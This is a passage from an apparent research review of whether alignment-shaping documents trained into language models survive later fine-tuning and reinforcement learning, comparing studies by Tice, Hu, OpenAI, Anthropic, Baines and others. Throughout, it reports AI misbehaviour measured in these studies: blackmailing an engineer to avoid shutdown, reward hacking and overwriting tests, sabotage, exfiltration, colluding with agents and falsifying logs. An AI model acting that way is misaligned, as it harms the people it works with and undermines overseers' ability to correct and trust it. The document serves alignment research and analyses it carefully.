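The result could also be due to chance, because the control and the misaligned-document model came from different pretraining runs. For the control, the team took a model from an earlier project and gave it the standard midtraining. Two other models started from the control's pretraining checkpoint and received documents about misbehaving AIs only late in training. After post-training, both were worse than the control, at 46.8 and 47.5 per cent. Perhaps only early exposure has the helpful effect that Li and colleagues describe, or perhaps the reversal happened by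 chance in one run. A second run with a different random seed would help to decide between these explanations. Until then, this result is weak evidence that bad documents make a model safer.

### Training on the model's own text

Hu and colleagues found that the documents' effects were larger and more common after HHH RL than after supervised fine-tuning. They think this is because supervised training uses outside text, while reinforcement learning uses text that the model generates. Training on the current model's own output is called on-policy training. In the simplest form, the two objectives are

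$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ext}}}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right] \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

where π is the model, x a prompt, y a response, π_ext whatever source wrote the training responses, and A the advantage defined earlier. In supervised fine-tuning every feature of the outside text pulls on the model, including features that have nothing to do with the task. In reinforcement learning a feature matters only if it goes along with a higher or lower reward among the model's own attempts.

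An invented example shows the consequence. Suppose a model boasts in 30 per cent of its answers to mathematics problems and gets half of its answers right, whether or not it boasts. If training rewards correct answers and ignores everything else, the correct answers it reinforces contain boasts 30 per cent of the time, so the habit stays where it was. Now suppose that boastful answers are right only 20 per cent of the time. The share of boasts among correct answers is then

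$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 15\%$$

and the habit weakens. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers of another model that never boasts would push the rate towards zero in both cases.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove a general version of this for rewards of 0 or 1. Under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges on the perfectly scoring model closest to the starting one. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ.

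Their experiments support the idea for skills, not dispositions. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on new tasks such as mathematics and measured how much worse it became at unrelated ones. At the same score on the new task, supervised fine-tuning degraded the old abilities far more than reinforcement learning did. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted this degradation well in a small image-recognition experiment (R² of 0.96) and moderately well in the language models (0.71).

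They also tested separately two ways in which reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning (SFT): it trains on the model's own text, and it penalises bad answers. Models trained only on their own correct answers forgot about as little as models trained with full reinforcement learning. Models trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from outside examples of both good and bad answers, forgot about as much as models trained with SFT. Preference training with DPO on other models' responses should therefore cause about as much forgetting as SFT.

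*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that a model forgets less when it trains on text it has recently generated itself. Supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions raised its score on them by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. Those tasks included two safety benchmarks, the closest these experiments come to measuring a disposition. Supervised training on answers the model had generated once, at the start, still caused heavy forgetting, but generating new answers before each pass through the data removed most of it.

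The two teams disagree about why, and Chen and colleagues found that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. It is also unclear how far the protection extends. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), a study of learning tasks in sequence, derives a bound in which forgetting on an earlier task depends on how far the model's behaviour drifts on that task's inputs. The KL penalty common in reinforcement learning limits drift only on the current task's inputs, so the model's behaviour can still change on inputs that the current training doesn't cover.

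This explanation fits the comparison that Hu and colleagues made, in which the anti-hacking documents still reduced reward hacking after HHH RL but not after supervised fine-tuning. However, the two kinds of post-training differed in more than who wrote the text. The preference model scored answers for honesty and harmlessness, and may well have rewarded some of the behaviour that the anti-hacking documents encouraged.

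Test overwriting is harder to reconcile with the simple account. The pro-hacking model attempted it so rarely that HHH RL would have had few or no attempts to penalise. On that account, the rate should not have changed, but it fell to zero or within error of zero. The penalty for other kinds of dishonesty may have generalised to test overwriting, or the effect of 0.07 points may have been too small to track reliably.

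The mechanism also doesn't explain the high retention in the other study. Tice and colleagues used outside text in both the supervised stage and DPO. That kind of training should weaken an existing disposition the most, but their models kept most of the effect.

### What the post-training data covers

Tice and colleagues explain part of their results differently. They suggest that post-training corrects mainly the behaviours its data covers and leaves the others as pretraining shaped them. Their documents concerned risks such as deception and power-seeking by the AI. The safety data in their post-training concerned misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information or toxic text, and came mainly from three public datasets (CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak). The model learned what to refuse, but got little training in behaviours such as accepting a shutdown.

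The control's small change in these scenarios is the best evidence for this. The personality results also support it. Post-training removed most of the documents' effect on the personality traits, and one question in that test, whether it is all right to destroy someone's business in revenge, is much like the harmful requests in ordinary safety data.

The results from Hu and colleagues are at least compatible with this explanation. Training for honesty and harmlessness applies directly to deceiving a user or sabotaging a test. It applies less clearly to writing a glowing phone review that the user asked for, or to agreeing with someone's politics, and a preference model may even score such answers highly. Traces of the documents remained in the phone reviews and the political agreement.

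Coverage does not explain everything. Tice and colleagues attribute their best model's slight decline in post-training, when misaligned choices rose from 9.2 to 12.4 per cent, to the mismatch. Missing data would explain why the rate did not fall, but not why it rose. The rise seems more likely to be ordinary wash-out, in which a large amount of unrelated training moves the model slightly back towards the control. Coverage also doesn't explain why the model with badly behaved documents improved by 24 points on scenarios that the safety data supposedly neglects.

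Neither team varied the post-training data to test this idea. An experiment could put copies of the document-trained model and the control through two versions of post-training, one with examples about deception and power-seeking by AIs and one with an equal number of examples about misuse, and compare how much of the documents' effect remains. If coverage is what matters, the effect on deception and power-seeking scenarios should shrink much more after the first version. Tice and colleagues call for open datasets about catastrophic misalignment, which would make this experiment easier to run.

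## Survival through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

Reasoning models undergo extensive reinforcement learning to improve their capabilities, which neither of the studies above included. Two later studies tested whether the effects of documents survive more realistic reinforcement learning. In March 2026, a team at OpenAI reported that training on documents about well-behaved AIs made little difference to a reasoning model, except on questions that resembled the documents. Two months later, a team at Anthropic reported that documents about Claude's values reduced misbehaviour in agentic tests, and that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

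Later papers cite the two results as conflicting. Baines and colleagues, for example, cite them when they call the evidence on midtraining mixed. But the experiments differ in so many ways that their results on survival may not conflict.

### Stories of AI choices, then mathematics and code

The OpenAI team started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained two of their three copies on 230,000 documents each (about 340 million tokens) from the set that Tice and colleagues had published. One copy's documents were about well-behaved AIs, and the other's were about misbehaving AIs. One document outlines a film about Astra, an AI that reviews another AI's code and has to choose between deception and honesty.

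All three copies then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training because it could have strengthened or interfered with the documents' effect. The finished models did about equally well on graduate-level science questions and competitive programming, so lost ability can't explain differences in their behavior.

The gap between the models narrowed as the tests became less similar to the documents. The table also shows what happened as reinforcement learning continued.

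| Tests | Good documents against bad | Both against no documents | Change during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions like those behind the documents | Good documents clearly ahead | No documents in between | Flat or slightly down with good documents or none; up and then down with bad ones |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, each ahead on one | Both higher or level on every test | Better on every test except blackmail |
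| Agentic tests | Mixed, no difference on average | No difference on average | Varied from test to test |

The model trained on bad documents did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs in fields such as health, law and engineering, which grades answers on qualities such as concern about long-term outcomes. The model trained on good documents did better on a scenario that tempts it to blackmail someone who is about to replace it. In the agentic tests, it was the best of the three models at avoiding collusion with other agents and falsified logs, but the worst on a task that involved verifying long documents.

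The team has no good explanation for the cases where bad documents helped. They suggest that a model that has read about alignment failures might need fewer examples to learn good tendencies through reinforcement learning, much as 4chan text seemed to make toxicity easier to train away. That is hard to reconcile with their pipeline, which did not directly reward good conduct. But chat scores did rise during reinforcement learning, so the models were learning something relevant. Some of the reversals could also be chance, since there was only one run for each set of documents and the differences went in both directions.

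### Values with reasons, then harmlessness training

*Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), grew out of a failure in Claude 4. In one fictional test, the model works as an email agent and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96 per cent of trials. The study uses a set of such tests, called honeypots, which also covers sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

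They concluded that the model was falling back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of AIs in dramatic stories. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, which gave it little guidance on what to do when it had tools and its existence was threatened. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

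The remedy was to change those expectations with documents. Some discuss Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have. Others are short stories in which an AI acts on those values and the narration describes its reasons and state of mind. None of the stories were specifically about blackmail or the other honeypots.

Training on as few as 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misbehaviour. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) that model good psychological habits, such as setting boundaries and staying calm in hard conversations, cut misbehaviour rates by a further factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the other documents alone. A mixture of more than 300 million tokens reduced blackmail from over 60 per cent to 25 per cent. The best reported result was a fall from 65 to 19 per cent, using a large document set that emphasised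 stories.

These figures all describe models that had been trained on the documents and then put through SFT, before any reinforcement learning, so they don't measure whether the dispositions survive it.

For the test of survival, the team prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model (Anthropic's smallest size):

1. a baseline with SFT on generic data, mostly harmless tasks such as mathematics and code with a little training in honest and harmless answers;
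2. the constitution documents, then the same generic SFT;
3. the constitution documents, then high-quality SFT on harmlessness;
4. the constitution documents, then SFT on questions about the model's own values and beliefs.

All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments chosen to target harmlessness. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the versions that started out more aligned kept their lead throughout, both in avoiding misbehaviour and in actively admirable conduct. The baseline's rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and levelled off early.

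Kutasov and colleagues go further and say that the documents and reinforcement learning interact positively. That would mean retention above 100 per cent, which is roughly the level at which the lead stays the same. The safer reading is that the lead did not shrink.

### Which differences matter

| | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Invented scenarios in which an AI chooses a good or bad action | Discussion of Claude's constitution, and stories of AIs that act on it |
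| Dose | 340 million tokens | 14 million to about 350 million tokens |
| Chat examples before reinforcement learning | Reasoning tasks, no safety data | Generic data with a little safety data, or targeted data on harmlessness or values |
| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, code and reasoning questions | Harmlessness environments |
| Tests far from the documents | Chat, scheming and cheating on impossible coding tasks | Blackmail, sabotage, framing and an automated audit |
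| Comparison models | No documents, and bad documents | No documents |

The amount of training text is the weakest explanation for the teams' different results. The OpenAI team wonder whether 340 million tokens was too little, but the Anthropic team got a clear effect from 14 million, and their largest sets were about the same size as OpenAI's. The models may differ in size, which would change the effect of a given number of tokens, though hardly by enough to reverse the comparison.

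The content of the documents is a better candidate, but the labels "choices" and "values with reasons" overstate the contrast, because the OpenAI documents also explain why the AI rejected the alternative. However, they don't give a general account of one character. Each describes an AI in a particular predicament, so a model could learn from thousands of them how AIs behave in stories about AI safety without concluding anything about how it should handle ordinary work, such as editing a spreadsheet.

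Another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, which used chat transcripts instead of documents, provides indirect evidence that reasons matter. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting honeypots reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

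Documents can influence how a heavily trained reasoning model behaves on coding tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* took a late checkpoint from the capability RL of o3, a larger OpenAI model, and trained it on one of two sets of documents. In one set, graders reward finishing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty; the other set swaps these preferences. The model broke an explicit promise of honesty in order to complete a coding task 87 per cent of the time after training on the first set, and 9 per cent after the second.

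The model was trained on those documents after the reinforcement learning, so no later training could have removed their effect. But they show that the lack of an effect in OpenAI's agentic tests is not a general limit on what documents can do. The documents that worked here described what the model's graders wanted, which apparently matters a great deal to a model at that stage of training.

Chat examples may matter because they connect the documents to the assistant. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. A pipeline with no alignment training, like OpenAI's, has no such fine-tuning for the documents to influence. The 14-million-token result is evidence against this explanation because it needed only generic chat data,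 but that data came from a production mixture and so included some examples of a well-behaved assistant.

The two teams also used different comparison models, which weakens the Anthropic result. Anthropic's baseline was trained without the documents, and Anthropic had no model trained on documents showing bad AI conduct. Some of the fall in blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent could therefore come from training on many documents about AI conduct, whether good or bad, as in OpenAI's chat tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of the constitution blackmailed less, which suggests that the content matters. However, models trained on more documents would tend to do better on both measures even if the content had no effect on blackmail.

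Both teams ran a version of the same blackmail scenario, so their results can be directly compared there, and they agree in direction. OpenAI's model trained on good documents did better than its model trained on bad ones, and the models trained on documents did substantially better than the one trained without them. This was also the only chat test on which reinforcement learning brought no general improvement. The disagreement is about OpenAI's other tests, most of which Kutasov and colleagues did not run.

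### Fading, or never having generalised

A model tested only after training may seem, as noted earlier, to have lost a behaviour it never had. To tell fading from a failure to generalise, researchers need the gap at several points during training. For a test E and a number of reinforcement learning steps t, the gap is

$$G_E(t) = d_E(t) - c_E(t)$$

with d for the document-trained model and c for the control, as before. If G is large at the start and shrinks, the effect has faded or the control has caught up. If G is near zero from the start, the disposition never generalised to that test. The invented scores below are percentages of well-behaved responses.

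| What happened | With documents, start → end | Control, start → end | Gap, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disposition survived | 90 → 91 | 60 → 62 | 30 → 29 |
| The disposition faded | 90 → 62 | 60 → 60 | 30 → 2 |
| The control caught up | 90 → 92 | 60 → 90 | 30 → 2 |
| It never generalised | 61 → 63 | 60 → 62 | 1 → 1 |

Two of these rows have the same gap at both ends and can be distinguished only by their separate scores. A developer would worry about the second row but be quite happy with the third.

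On questions like those in the documents, the dispositions seem to have survived in OpenAI's results. The scores of the model trained on good documents and the model trained without any both stayed flat or slipped slightly, so the gap between them can't have changed much. The model trained on bad documents improved and then got worse again, which doesn't fit a steady fading of the documents' effect. The gaps were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, but all three models also scored much higher, which leaves less room for a gap, and they reasoned before answering.

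The OpenAI team's summary, that the effects of the bad documents tend to disappear after reasoning post-training, is stronger than these results support. In discussing the chat tests, the team says the effect fades with distance from the midtraining data, which describes how the effect varies between kinds of test, not how it changes over training. The models trained on good and bad documents had similar chat scores, which suggests that the documents' content never generalised to the chat tests. The control's chat scores rose during reinforcement learning, so any general benefit from reading about AI may have shrunk because the control caught up.

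The Anthropic experiment had a gap on agentic tests when reinforcement learning began, and it persisted. So the two teams disagree mainly about whether documents change agentic behaviour in the first place. When either team had a clear effect before reinforcement learning, it seems to have lasted.

Harmlessness training is a mild test of whether values learned from documents last, because it pushes the model in the same direction as documents about good values. Capability RL is a harsher test, but OpenAI applied it after training on documents that had no clear effect on agentic behaviour. Neither experiment shows whether a disposition that has generalised widely survives long training on mathematics and code.

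Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0 per cent on the agentic misalignment tests. Those models went through full production training, but their training combined the documents with better chat data and more varied harmlessness environments. There was no control, so it is unclear how much the documents contributed by the end of training.

Measuring the gap between a midtrained model and its control at intervals is not difficult. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) did this for coding skill, comparing the two after SFT and again after 10, 15 and 20 steps of reinforcement learning. The midtrained model started about two points ahead on a benchmark of real software fixes and kept its lead in each comparison. This was one run of 20 steps, which is far too short to tell us about a disposition, but repeating the comparison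 throughout a full run would be enough.

### Why reinforcement learning might preserve a trait

There is a theoretical reason to expect some traits to last. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers a model that chooses among a few actions, with one parameter θ for each. The probability of action i is

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

and training on the average reward changes each parameter at the rate

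$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where r̄ is the current average reward. An action gains more if it is better than average, and also if the model already takes it often.

Suppose a model solves a task honestly 40 per cent of the time, solves it with a hidden bad motive 20 per cent of the time, and fails otherwise. Both kinds of success earn 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.6. The parameter for honest solutions grows at a rate of 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16, and the parameter for badly motivated ones grows at 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.08. Honest solutions start out twice as common and pull further ahead, although both earn the same reward. If badly motivated solutions had started out more common, they would have pulled ahead instead.

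In the earlier example of a model that boasts in its answers to mathematics problems, the habit did not change because boasting was independent of how the model solved the problem. In this toy model, by contrast, each combination of motive and action has its own parameter. Real networks share parameters in far messier ways, so the toy model is a reason to look for this effect, not evidence that it occurs.

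Suppose honest work succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks, for an average reward of 0.8, while cheating always earns 1. A model that rarely cheats at the start learns honest work first, because it hardly ever tries cheating. With enough further training, it still moves to cheating because cheating earns more. Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't believe their methods would stop a model learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

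The toy model also covers only behaviour that occurs in the training tasks. Blackmail does not come up in algebra problems, so if training on them changes a model's tendency to blackmail, the change is a side effect of learning algebra. The post proposes testing each such trait on its own tasks throughout reinforcement learning, which amounts to plotting G for each trait.

### An experiment that would decide

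The most informative additional experiment would be to put the first two Anthropic models (the baseline and the one with documents and generic SFT) through long capability RL instead of harmlessness training. If the gap on the honeypots shrank while the control did not change, then capability RL does weaken dispositions of this kind. If the gap held, the lack of an effect in OpenAI's agentic tests would seem to be due to which documents they used.

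A fuller version would start from one base model and cross four sets of documents (constitution and stories, good scenarios, bad scenarios, unrelated text) with the two kinds of reinforcement learning, then test each of the eight runs at regular intervals on all of both teams' tests. It would repeat the runs with different random seeds and ideally use more than one size of model. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used 300 million tokens of documents to limit what a 120-billion-parameter model learned from harmful training data, but the result did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters in the same family. Two laboratories' models could easily differ in the same way.

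Geodesic Research, the Cambridge group behind the study by Tice and colleagues, plans a similar experiment. In *Announcing Geodesic Research*, the group objects that the Anthropic study did not use reinforcement learning that works against alignment and did not give enough detail for others to replicate it. It intends to rebuild the midtraining and SFT stages on large open models, mostly one it considers about as capable as o4-mini, and then apply the kind of agentic reinforcement learning that developers use in production. Such training may reward bad habits as well as ignore good ones. If a disposition disappeared, researchers would need a second arm trained on clean mathematics and code to tell whether the rewards had overridden it or it had faded because training did not reinforce it.

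## How later data removes a disposition: unrelated and contradicting training

Later training can remove a disposition in two ways. Wash-out happens when unrelated data weakens the disposition as a side effect. Override happens when the new data contradicts the disposition, by showing or rewarding behaviour that the disposition would not produce. For example, a model that has read many documents about an honest AI might become less honest through wash-out after training on a million algebra solutions, or through override after training on a few hundred coding tasks that reward lying to the user.

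Unrelated training can also cause reversion by weakening the effects of post-training that had suppressed an older disposition. The same harmless data could therefore weaken a good disposition in one model and revive a bad one in another.

### Training on unrelated data

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) directly test whether later training washes out a disposition in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They used two versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had released with their work on model spec midtraining. Both had gone through SFT on Claude-written answers that apply a philosophy of impermanence, which is meant to reduce self-interested misbehaviour. One had first been trained on synthetic documents about that philosophy.

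The test of misbehaviour is the average rate of harmful action in two kinds of scenario, labelled "murder" and "exfiltration" (secretly copying something out of a system). The original Qwen model scores between 40 and 46 per cent, and both trained versions score far lower. De la Fuente and Conmy then continued SFT on generic instructions with answers that Qwen itself had written, and tracked how much of the improvement disappeared:

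$$L = \frac{m_{\text{later}} - m_{\text{trained}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{trained}}}$$

where m is the rate of misbehaviour. At its worst point, the version with SFT alone had lost 88 per cent of its improvement. The version that had also read the documents had lost 39 per cent. In terms of retention, that is 12 per cent against 61.

The documents seem to have made the behaviour much more durable, but there was only one run of each version. Both versions had the SFT, so the result doesn't show that a disposition learned from documents alone would last as long. There was also no version trained on the same amount of unrelated text.

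The average could also conceal a disposition that lasts in one kind of scenario, exfiltration or murder, but not in the other. In a separate evaluation before any further training, the version with documents misbehaved less on average (4.3 against 12.3 per cent), but all of the improvement came from exfiltration, where its rate was zero against 20 per cent. Its murder rate was higher, at 8.7 against 4.7 per cent.

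The harmless data eroded the good behaviour because its answers came from Qwen as it was before the alignment SFT, so they pulled the model back towards its old way of writing. The later training also restored much of the model's lost score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which the SFT on Claude's answers had cut from 70 per cent to 46.

This is compatible with the protective effect of on-policy training, because an earlier version of the model, not the current one, had written the text.

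The order of training made a large difference. De la Fuente and Conmy used replay, mixing 2,956 generic examples answered by Qwen into the 9,963 alignment examples from the start. Across three runs, the model misbehaved in only 4 per cent of cases and scored 69 per cent on GPQA. When they instead added the same kind of generic data after the alignment training, the GPQA score recovered just as well (71 per cent), but misbehaviour rose to 41 per cent, about the level of the original model. The 41 per cent figure comes from a separate, older run, so the size of the contrast is approximate. The results suggest that unrelated data does little harm to the desired behaviour while examples of it remain in the training mix, but a lot once they are removed.

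How much later training erodes the behaviour also depends on which parameters it updates. Much of this work uses LoRA, which freezes the model's parameters and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Continuing to train the same adapter eroded the behaviour more than training a new adapter or all of the parameters did. Developers normally train all of the parameters, so their later training might erode the behaviour less than the 88 per cent figure implies.

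### A small set of documents about animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested whether later training removes a value that ordinary post-training hardly addresses. They trained Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B on fewer than 3,000 synthetic documents that associate being a helpful, honest and harmless AI with compassion towards animals. The documents describe competent institutions as considering animal welfare and getting better results by doing so, but they never state that anyone should care about animals.

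On 26 questions about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 77 per cent, against 40 per cent for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs with similar content. The documents had an advantage in this comparison because they provided 5.12 million tokens to learn from, while the pairs provided 0.19 million.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh then fine-tuned the models on general instructions unrelated to animals. The advantage from the documents had disappeared after 5,000 examples. The training was fairly gentle, with a smaller adapter than before and a quarter of the usual learning rate.

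The paper nevertheless lists among its contributions that the gains "survive subsequent conventional fine-tuning". The specific result is better evidence than this general claim, and the abstract concludes that interventions of this kind may need explicit measures to preserve them. How much compassion the model lost is less clear. If the advantage is measured against the model trained on question-and-answer pairs, both models could still be more compassionate than one trained on neither the documents nor the pairs.

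Both the documents and the later training were tiny by industrial standards, so we can't infer from this result how a production model would behave. The result does show that writing a value in the style of pretraining text is not enough to make it as durable as something learned in pretraining.

### Practising some rules and losing others

Baines and colleagues tested a case between unrelated and contradicting data. They invented a programming language, "Python 4", in which every line ends with two semicolons and functions cannot return values. They trained models on documents about the language, then fine-tuned them on worked solutions that use four of its rules. Four other rules, such as writing AND in capitals, appear in the documents but never in the solutions.

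Before this fine-tuning, the models often followed the four missing rules on problems designed to call for them, but they did so less often afterwards. The table shows the rates and the retention, calculated against control models that had never read about Python 4 and hardly ever followed these rules.

| Model | Tokens of documents | Before | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples | Retention |
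|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 22M | 47.7% | 25.2% | 9.2% | 20% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56M | 59.6% | 59.2% | 24.2% | 41% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 200M | 74.6% | 67.8% | 49.6% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 40M | 39.1% | 41.2% | 8.4% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40M | 49.2% | 45.5% | 26.2% | 53% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 40M | 40.6% | 27.7% | 10.5% | 26% |

In the upper half of the table, larger models retain more, but they were also trained on more documents. When each model was trained on 40 million tokens, the largest retained only about as much as the smallest. Training GLM-4.5-Air on five times as much text raised its retention from 26 to 67 per cent. These are single runs, and the rates for individual rules vary considerably.

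This looks like wash-out, because nothing in the solutions contradicts the missing rules. But a model could also learn from a thousand examples that Python 4 consists only of the four rules that keep appearing. Omitting a rule weakly contradicts it when the training data is about the same subject.

### Reversion and elasticity

Tice and colleagues cite the elasticity that Ji and colleagues found as one reason to shape behaviour during pretraining. They saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned their own post-trained models on benign data. Rates of misaligned choices drifted back towards their levels before post-training.

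If the models returned completely to their rates before post-training, the control would worsen by less than 4 points on the article questions, because post-training had barely changed it. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs would improve slightly, since its rate had risen during post-training. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs would worsen the most, by about 24 points, so its surprising improvement is the result most at risk from reversion.

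Ji and colleagues offer a formal reason to expect this. They treat a trained model as a way of compressing its training data, and ask how its fit to each dataset changes when a little more data arrives. Under idealised assumptions about how the data is distributed, they derive a relation of roughly this form:

$$|\Delta_{\text{alignment}}| \approx k\,|\Delta_{\text{pretraining}}|, \qquad k = \frac{N_{\text{pretraining}}}{N_{\text{alignment}}}$$

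Here Δ is the change in fit to a dataset and N is the dataset's size. Fit to the smaller dataset changes far more. The models of Tice and colleagues had 550 billion tokens of base training and about 4 billion of supervised fine-tuning, so k, the ratio of the two, is around 140.

The relation is a limited account of dispositions because it describes fit to a whole dataset, and a tendency to behave in one way could vanish while that fit hardly changes. The formula also depends on the sizes of the datasets and doesn't specify which one a batch of planted documents belongs to. Tice and colleagues' 5.5 billion tokens, spread throughout base training, plausibly count as part of the large dataset. A few million tokens added at the end, like the documents about animals, are more like the small dataset and would be just as vulnerable to later training as alignment data.

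### Charter and Coin

To study override, Baines and colleagues built a fictional world called Dispatch, where AI clerks assign trading voyages to ships' crews. Two motives could explain a clerk's choice. A clerk with the Charter motive applies written rules that ignore cost. A crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has done fewer than three runs that week, and holds any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, with further rules for breaking ties. A clerk with the Coin motive picks the crew with the lowest total quote.

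The experiment has four steps.

1. The team trains one copy of a base model on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, another on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control on ordinary text. The documents are mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text as replay.
2. All three copies get the same 100 million tokens of general instruction training.
3. All three then train on 8,192 example assignments. These are ambiguous, meaning that the Charter and the lowest price pick the same crew, so the right answer doesn't reveal the motive behind it. The answer is a single line naming the crew.
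4. The test uses new cases in which the two motives pick different crews.

With GLM-4.5-Air and 190 million tokens of documents, the Charter-trained model chose the Charter's crew 90 per cent of the time, and the Coin-trained model chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent. The control chose the Charter's crew 37 per cent of the time and the cheapest crew 55 per cent. Both motives therefore survived a lot of unrelated training, and the ambiguous examples did not remove them.

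The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with cases where the motives disagree and the answer is the cheapest crew. The Charter-trained model's rate of Charter choices fell from 90 to 13 per cent. The control's rate also changed, so the fairest measure is the gap between the two rates.

| Model and tokens of documents | Ambiguous examples only: Charter-trained, control | With 164 contradicting examples: Charter-trained, control | Gap before → after |
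|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 50M | 65%, 22% | 9%, 8% | 43 → 1 points |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190M | 75%, 43% | 5%, 10% | 32 → −5 points |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190M | 90%, 37% | 13%, 5% | 53 → 8 points |

In GLM-4.5-Air, about 15 per cent of the documents' effect remained, and in the two smaller models essentially none did. Training on more documents barely helped, as a GLM model trained on a billion tokens of Charter documents still fell to 17 per cent.

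The result was different when the 164 examples favoured the Charter. The Coin-trained GLM model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92 to 46 per cent, but the control's rate also fell by 46 points, from 55 to 9 per cent, so the documents' effect stayed at 37 points. Baines and colleagues call this the only clear case of resistance. In the corresponding Gemma 27B model, the effect shrank from 37 points to 6.

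Another test varied the price of the Charter's crew. After training on only ambiguous examples, the Charter-trained model kept choosing that crew as it became more expensive. After training on the 164 contradicting examples, the model chose it less often as the price rose. The contradicting examples therefore seem to have taught the model to weigh cost, which the Charter doesn't mention.

### How much contradicting data was there?

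The paper gives three sizes for the contradicting data: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. The data consists of 164 examples of 300 to 1,200 tokens each, or between 49,000 and 197,000 tokens in total, and the model trained on them twice. The 80,000 figure is consistent with one pass through the examples (about 490 tokens each), and the 180,000 figure with two (about 550 tokens each). The 45,000 figure is too low even for one pass.

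The best estimate is therefore that the contradicting examples contained around 80,000 tokens, which the model saw twice. It saw 190 million tokens of documents, in four passes through 47.5 million. Counting repeats, the model saw about a thousand times as many tokens of documents as of contradicting examples.

It took even less contradicting text than that, because the loss covers only the answer, which is about 2 per cent of each example. The rest describes the voyage and the crews. Roughly 1,600 tokens of answers, seen twice, were enough to cancel most of the documents' effect.

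### Rules that nobody demonstrated later

Developers hope documents can cover situations that later examples leave out. Baines and colleagues tested this with later examples that left out two of the Charter's seven rules (the weekly limit and one of the tie-breakers). This time every example followed the Charter.

Both the Charter-trained model and the control learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, and the documents added nothing there beyond what the examples taught. On cases that depended on the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53 per cent of the time after the Charter documents, against 19 per cent for the control. For Gemma 27B the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The documents had some effect, but too little to make either model reliable on these two rules.

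Much of this effect came from demonstrations inside the documents. By default, about half of the Charter documents contain a worked case with named crews and figures, and the rest only discuss the practice. Replacing the worked cases for the two missing rules with more discussion reduced the benefit. The paper reports the reduction as "a factor of 0.73" for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 for Gemma 27B, which could be either the share of the benefit lost or the share kept.

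A cleaner comparison, on Gemma 12B, removed the worked cases for every rule. After training on ambiguous examples, the control model made the Charter choice 22 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the model given the normal documents and 37 per cent for the model given documents containing only discussion. About two-thirds of the gain therefore depended on worked cases, so some of what looks like a disposition learned from descriptions is closer to learning from demonstrations written as prose.

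### What the models still know

The Charter-trained GLM model that had switched to picking the cheapest crew followed the Charter in 13 per cent of test cases, compared with 90 per cent for the one that hadn't switched. In conversation, the two were almost indistinguishable. Baines and colleagues gave both a multiple-choice quiz on the seven rules, asked how they would pick a crew, and had them choose between following a rule and making more money. They also asked about unrelated settings, such as breaking a tie between two equally qualified nurses, to see whether the models would apply the Charter's rules there. The two gave similar answers throughout.

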